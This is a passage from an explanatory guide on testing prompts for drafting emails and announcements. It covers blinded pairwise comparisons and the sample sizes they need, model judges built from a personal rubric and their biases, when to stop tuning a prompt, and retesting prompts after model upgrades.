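The requests have to differ, because thirty pairs of drafts for the same email would show only which prompt suits that email. Blinding can fail if one prompt gives its drafts an obvious trait, such as very short paragraphs. A colleague who has seen neither prompt is then a better judge.

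Suppose the new prompt wins 20 of the 30 comparisons. This is less convincing than it looks, because if the prompts were equally good, one or the other would still win at least 20 times in about 10% of such tests (a two-sided p-value of about 0.10). The usual 5% standard requires 21 wins. Twenty wins are compatible with a true preference rate for the new prompt of anywhere from about 49% to 81%.

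The number of comparisons a test needs depends on the size of the difference. If p is the true share of comparisons that the new prompt would win, a test at the 5% standard with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs approximately:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5))²

| True preference for the new prompt | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 783 |
| 60% | about 194 |
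| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

In 30 comparisons, a new prompt that is truly preferred 60% of the time would win 21 or more only 18% of the time. Most users therefore can't measure small improvements in style, and a disappointing result doesn't prove that the new prompt is no better. They should test changes that might have a large effect, such as new sample emails or a different description of the reader, rather than swaps of synonyms.

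Trying many prompts also raises the risk of accepting a useless one by chance. If someone tests ten useless rewordings, each on 30 fresh pairs, and accepts any that wins at least 20 times, the chance of accepting at least one is about 40%. A prompt that wins one of many tests should have to win again on new requests.

### Turning taste into a rubric

Few people will read 194 pairs of announcements, but a second model can if the user gives it a rubric. Anthropic recommends that Claude Code users have separate agents check Claude's work against a personal rubric, but it doesn't report how often the agents' verdicts match the users' own.

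A user can build a rubric from actual choices:

1. Compare about 20 pairs of drafts and write down the reason for each choice.
2. Turn the recurring reasons into criteria that another person could apply. "The first sentence states what customers can now do" is usable, but "engaging" is not.
3. In a new conversation, give a second model the rubric and 30 further pairs that the user has already judged. Have it judge each pair in both orders, and count a changed verdict as a tie.
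4. Compare its choices with the user's, revise the criteria behind the disagreements, and test the new version on fresh pairs.

Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of how often the judge agrees with the user. If they agree on 24 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%.

Even random mistakes by the judge make a test much less sensitive. Suppose the user would prefer the new prompt's draft 70% of the time, and the judge matches the user's choice 75% of the time regardless of which draft is better. The judge will then pick the new prompt's draft 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect the preference rises from 47 to 194, which is practical when a model does the reading.

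Extra comparisons don't correct a model judge's consistent mistakes, such as preferring more formal sentences than the user wants. Yang and colleagues warn that model judges can prefer output from their own model family, so it is safer to use a judge and a writing model from different companies.

A rubric leaves out whatever the user can't put into words, so a model asked to revise an email repeatedly for a higher score may raise the score without improving the email. A rubric is better for finding faults and discarding weak drafts, and the user can then choose among the rest.

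### When to stop prompting

Tuning a prompt is more worthwhile the more often it will be reused. If an hour of tuning saves three minutes of editing per announcement, the user recovers that hour after 20 announcements. If the only remaining fault is one awkward sentence, correcting it by hand is usually quicker than changing the prompt. For users who would rather have the model correct it, OpenAI suggests telling the model to preserve the author's content and wording, which should keep the rest of the text unchanged.

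If the same fault persists across two or three substantially different prompts, more rewording is unlikely to remove it. If the task is difficult, the user can allow more reasoning or choose a stronger model. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) describes a case in which changing the model solved the problem. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an organisation that needs hundreds of texts in one voice and already has good examples. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning succeeded with expert readers where a long, careful prompt had failed.

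### Why to retest after an upgrade

A prompt that suits one model can make its successor less accurate. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt for grade-school maths problems that forbade the model to use common sense or outside knowledge. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with this prompt and 93 with a simple request to think step by step, a difference small enough to be chance. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the strict prompt and 96.36% with the simple one. Khan found that the strict rules made GPT-5 read the questions too literally.

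Users can't predict from one model whether a prompting technique will help or hurt another. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three model families on 218 programming tasks. Structured prompts helped the newer GPT model less than the older one, or even hurt it, while the newer Qwen model still gained substantially from worked examples. All the models in that study are now old. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two elaborate techniques helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse.

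An upgrade can also break behavior that users relied on but never asked for in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that after a model update, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

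To prepare for a model upgrade, a user can keep 10 to 20 past requests with their best results, and a list of everything a good result needs, including what the prompt leaves unsaid. After the upgrade, the user runs each request twice, once with the old prompt and once with a shorter version that keeps only the facts, the audience, the purpose and the examples. Checking the results against the list will catch a broken word limit or a missing price, and comparing each pair without knowing which prompt produced which result should reveal any large change in style. If the shorter prompt does as well, the user can drop the rest of the old one. If the new model can do more than the old one, it is also worth asking for more, as the DALL-E 3 users did.
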